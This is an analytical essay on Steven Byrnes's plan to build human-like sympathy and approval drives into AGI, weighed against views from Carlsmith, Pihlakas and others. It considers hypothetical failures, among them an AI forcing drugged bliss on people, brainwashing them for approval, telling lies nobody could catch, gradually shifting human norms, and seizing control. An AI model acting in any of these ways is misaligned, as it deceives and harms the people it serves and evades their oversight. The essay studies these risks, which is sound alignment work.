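| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: it is rewarding if a friend feels pleasure and unpleasant if the friend suffers | Approval Reward: it is rewarding if a friend thinks well of the agent and unpleasant if the friend thinks badly of it |
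| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: it is rewarding if an enemy suffers | Provocation Reward: it is rewarding to anger an enemy |

Byrnes would build the two drives toward friends into an AGI and have it learn whom it was dealing with, what people felt and what pleased them.

Byrnes thinks that a powerful system with Sympathy Reward alone would be a disaster, even though sympathy sounds like the obvious drive to choose. The drive rewards the system when people feel pleasure and do not suffer. A constant supply of heroin would make people feel better than ordinary life does, so the system might tie everyone down and drug them against their wishes. It might even kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Pleasure usually accompanies a good human life, but a powerful enough system could produce it in other ways. This would be an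 outer gap, like the one between sweetness and nutrition.

Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. Someone who cares what his friends think of him will not drug them against their will, because they would be horrified. Byrnes thinks the drive also teaches people, over time, to take pride in being honest, helpful and respectful of what others want. Such a person keeps a promise because he wants to be someone who keeps promises, without first calculating the results. Byrnes believes that in humans these motives come from Approval Reward, and that only motives like these can make a powerful system less ruthless.

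Byrnes's Approval Reward rewards a system for being liked, but he wants the system to learn to be honest even when a lie would make it better liked. His plan therefore depends on the right kind of difference between the reward and the learned goal, though most designers treat such a difference as a fault.

Byrnes finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and the effects of the two together harder still. Nobody can test the full proposal, because the kind of system he has in mind does not exist. The experiments on agents that share a partner's hunger are relevant only to sympathy.

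### Whom would the drive count as a person?

A system with Sympathy Reward could go wrong by caring about too few things or too many. If it did not see humans as deserving sympathy, it might be as indifferent to them as people are to bacteria. If it saw teddy bears as deserving sympathy, it might spend resources on them that people needed.

Byrnes thinks humans recognise one another through simple innate cues, including faces, ways of walking, the sound of speech and soft touch. These cues reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but people vary a lot in how they feel about things in between. Some people care about flies. Others think of bees as little machines until their friends start to care about bees. Byrnes speculates that before about 1300 to 800 BC, people in the Near East reacted to realistic statues as if they were alive, which would explain why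 people fed and dressed the statues.

People also have some control over their sympathy, and they sometimes use it badly. Feeling for someone who suffers is unpleasant, so Sympathy Reward gives people a motive to stop sympathizing with that person. A system with the same drive would have the same motive. If it could stop regarding a suffering group as people, its distress would end at once, with much less effort than helping them would take.

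Designers might build better drives than evolution did, because software can already detect faces and speech. But detectors respond to proxies, which have often been unreliable. Newborns look longer at three dark blobs when they are arranged like a face, and a drive that responded to anything face-like could lead an AI system to serve pictures and dolls.

The reward function would also have to recognise human emotions using concepts the system had learned for itself. Byrnes leans toward letting the system watch a lot of video, then having programmers find and label its concepts of emotions. Video could support sympathy, but a drive for approval would require the system to interact with live people who judged its actions. He notes that the designers, unlike parents of teenagers, could at least choose whose approval the system cared about.

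If the programmers keep training the system on their labels, it will eventually meet situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the system will keep learning and changing its concepts until the old training no longer means what it did. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but leans toward continuing, partly because people also keep revising their reactions throughout their lives.

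### When nobody can catch the agent

People may behave well largely because others can find out when they do not. Byrnes has long been unsure whether this ruins his plan, and he presents the issue as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. That thought depends on some chance of getting caught. A system far more intelligent than anyone around it could invent lies that nobody would ever detect. If it wanted only admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains to make them admire it more. On this view, Approval Reward makes people cooperate only when they have roughly equal power. People do often behave badly when they have unchecked power over others.

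The optimist answers that people also care about approval they could never receive. Some try to live up to a cartoon character, and no one is tempted to brainwash a fictional character. Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the listener would not mind it, but hardly worries about annoying people when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he is protecting his pride in being honest and correct more than his reputation. The optimist also thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly humble despite having a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years.

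The example of Singapore is weak evidence because Lee still depended on millions of other people, and because one ruler can stay humble while many others do not. The point about pride is stronger, but it comes from the introspection of one man, who grew up among people who could catch him. His pride may now survive without the risk of being caught, but this does not show that it could have developed without that risk, or that it would last for centuries in a system that never faced it.

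Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if someone has set up the system in the right way. He adds that fear of getting caught is no substitute for kindness, because a ruthless system with that fear would wait to act until it had a plan that could not fail.

### Does concern for results win in the end?

A system with both drives would want people to feel pleasure and also want to respect their norms. Byrnes's pessimist worries that the system would satisfy both drives by gradually changing the norms. No single step would offend anyone, but after enough steps people might accept the drugged life they would once have refused. The optimist replies that a system intelligent enough to do this would notice what it was doing, and that its pride in respecting people would give it a reason not to.

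The optimist then argues more generally that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would make the system force bliss on everyone, while an extremely weak one would have no effect. A range of strengths in between should therefore do some good without overwhelming the system's other motives. Even Byrnes's pessimist more or less accepts this.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the conclusion does not follow. Let *s* be the strength of Sympathy Reward. Suppose a small kindness adds 1 unit of pleasure and takes 0.01 units of effort, so the system is kind only if *s* is greater than 0.01. Forced bliss would add a million units of pleasure but reduce pride by 1,000 units, so the system chooses it whenever *s* is greater than 0.001. Any value of *s* high enough to produce kindness therefore also produces forced bliss.

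If the reward for other people's pleasure levels off, so that forced bliss can never count for more than 10,000 units, the system chooses forced bliss only if *s* is greater than 0.1. Any setting between 0.01 and 0.1 gives kindness without forced bliss. In this model, Byrnes's plan needs something like the bounded objectives that Pihlakas recommends. The model assumes that a large enough benefit can outweigh pride, and Byrnes might say that no benefit can outweigh real pride. But then people's safety would depend on the system having that kind of pride, and the designers would have to find out how to produce it.

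Human history does not clearly support either side. The optimist observes that ordinary people do not force others into a life of artificial pleasure, while the pessimist suspects that humanity is slowly moving that way anyway. Byrnes thinks a balance is possible in principle but that designers could easily miss it.

### Pride in finding things out

The plan depends on what the system learns to be proud of, and Byrnes describes two ways pride can develop. A man might become a proud wine expert because the people he admires value wine. Or he might love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being like them.

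Byrnes distrusts pride that comes from other people's approval. Suppose a system wants the approval of a person, Hugh. When Hugh approves, he is always pleased, but the system may not have been honest. The system is therefore likely to learn to seem honest rather than to be honest. Seeming honest is also easier to learn, because Hugh reacts directly to how the system comes across. Training on people's feedback has already made some AI systems more convincing but no more accurate.

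He prefers to begin with a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding, a drive that has nothing to do with people. He thinks that in humans this drive can grow into pride in being honest and clear with others, as he believes it did in him. He would like to build a system that resembles an argumentative researcher. It would have read-only access to books and websites, try to work out how the world could survive more dangerous AI, and tell people what it thought even when they did not want to hear it.

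Byrnes admits that he would never have designed anything as convoluted as this plan if humans had not provided the example. He also admits that he does not yet understand part of how the dislike of confusion turns into honesty, and that he may like the idea because the system would resemble him. He writes of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it remains his favourite only because the others seem worse.

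### Who chooses among the instincts?

Byrnes would copy only part of human nature. He would leave out spite toward enemies, bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst. He also thinks play, loneliness, lust and the drive to make others afraid are of no use for AI safety. He would leave out love as a separate drive, because he thinks the brain produces it in much the same way as sympathy and the desire for approval. He disagrees with Hinton about love, at least about what a designer needs to build.

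Spite and sympathy are equally innate, so innateness cannot explain why Byrnes keeps sympathy and drops spite. Posidonius and Mencius had the same difficulty when they ranked some natural inclinations above others. Byrnes predicts what a powerful system with each drive would do, then judges the results by what he and, he believes, the vast majority of people would want. He rejects a universe of hedonium on these grounds, although Sympathy Reward would favour it.

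This is not a serious objection to Byrnes, because he isn't making a cradle argument. He treats instincts as useful because people have seen what they tend to produce, and he says it would be surprising if the best plan turned out to imitate biology. His basic argument is that if humans can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like system should be able to do so too. This requires some human motives to have good effects, whether or not those motives are innate.

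Byrnes has a good reason for thinking that an AI system could do without spite, which people sometimes defend as necessary for standing up to bullies. He argues that a system could oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims, by working out what would stop the bully. The same reasoning doesn't show that a system could do without sympathy, because a system that is working out what to do needs some goal to work toward.

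But designers may not be able to include only the drives they approve of. Byrnes thinks people sympathise partly by briefly simulating what someone else feels, so a system that had never felt spite might misread a spiteful person. He suggests designers might have to include a little spite after all, or include it only during training.

Another of his choices shows how much moral judgement the selection involves. He would tune the drive to respond to people but not animals, and trust people to ensure that the system treats animals well. He adds that people generally want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. Anyone who thinks animals matter even when helping them requires sacrifice will consider this a bad choice. Studying human instincts more closely will not settle the disagreement, since human sympathy extends to animals only some of the time.

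Sharon Street's view of value offers the most natural defence of selecting drives in this way. If value depends on our attitudes, we can judge a drive only by our other drives, and there is nothing wrong with that. Most people who weigh their spite against their sympathy probably wish they had less spite. But the result then depends on who does the weighing. A small group of programmers would choose for everyone, and evolution may have biased their preferences, as Dale and Saad warn about human preferences generally. Asking the finished system whether the programmers chose well would not help, because its answer would depend on the drives they gave it.

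### How human must a safe system be?

Joe Carlsmith questions how much safety depends on human-like motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI systems to develop goals so alien that a powerful system would destroy humanity in pursuing them. Carlsmith accepts that AI systems' motives may be quite alien, but argues that a system with such motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

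The disagreement is partly about what the system is for. If people hand the future over to a system that pursues its own goals as hard as it can, a small flaw in those goals could be fatal. A system that carries out limited instructions and does not try to seize power can have strange goals without doing much harm. For example, a spam filter may rely on features of an email that no person would notice and still sort nearly all the mail correctly. Its reliance on those features matters only if it leads to serious mistakes on the mail people actually receive.

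If Carlsmith is right, designers do not need to reproduce sympathy or pride, and the selection problem becomes much less urgent. They only need to build an AI that reliably refuses to deceive people or take control, and they can let humans decide what is worth valuing.

Byrnes would doubt that such a system could be both safe and useful enough. He considers an AGI that simply wants to help people with whatever they are doing. He expects it to flatter them if it wants their approval now, and to manipulate them if it wants their approval eventually. He also thinks people would not ask it to do enough about the next, more dangerous AGI. This last doubt depends on his scenario, in which the danger is only months or years away and compute is cheap.

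The doubt about flattery does not depend on the scenario. It raises the question of how well good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, which experiments can partly answer. A little variety in training prevented most of the CoinRun agents' failures. This result supports Carlsmith in cases where designers can anticipate the important situations and the first mistake is not catastrophic. But a system powerful enough to take control would face some of the most important situations only once it had the opportunity to do so, and designers could not safely rehearse them.

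Carlsmith's argument also concerns safety, which is a lower standard than having worthwhile goals. A system could obey every instruction and care about nothing of value. Many people would be satisfied with that in a tool, but less so if the system had to make decisions no one had foreseen, because it would then have only its own motives to guide it.

### Drives or upbringing?

All these proposals except Carlsmith's assume that what designers build in matters a lot. The opposite view is that training data and upbringing matter more. Developers of today's language models rely heavily on both. They train a model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then use examples and feedback to give it the character they want. Nobody writes sympathy into the reward function, yet the models can discuss people's feelings in detail and often respond considerately.

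Sarma and Hay concede part of this view. They point out that a child can learn a culture's customs without living through its history, and they expect an AI system to learn most of what is distinctively human in the same way. Xunzi would have gone further, since he thought people became good through teachers and ritual.

Byrnes accepts that culture matters but thinks genes explain much of the variation in adults' motives, so he plans to study personality differences. If people have the same drives in different strengths, comparing people might show which strengths produce someone who cares about the truth and which produce someone who tells others what they want to hear.

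That research could be useful, but it cannot establish that drives matter more than upbringing in an AI system. Personality studies compare people who all have human drives and nearly all grew up among other people. They can therefore show what happens when a drive is somewhat stronger or weaker, but not how a human upbringing would affect a system with no human drives, or how human drives would affect a system that had no childhood.

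The language models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested had presumably been trained on a lot of human advice about moderation, but they still sometimes pursued one quantity without limit. Learning what people value is evidently not enough to make a model act on it consistently. But these models had also been through later training that rewarded them for particular answers, which may have weakened any moderation they had learned from text.

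Researchers could separate the effects of reward and experience in simple agents by varying one while holding the other fixed, then comparing how much each change affected the way the agents treated one another. The experiment with agents that shared a partner's hunger was a small step in this direction. Agents that only observed a partner's distress had the relevant information but still did not help, so the drive made the difference, at least in that case.
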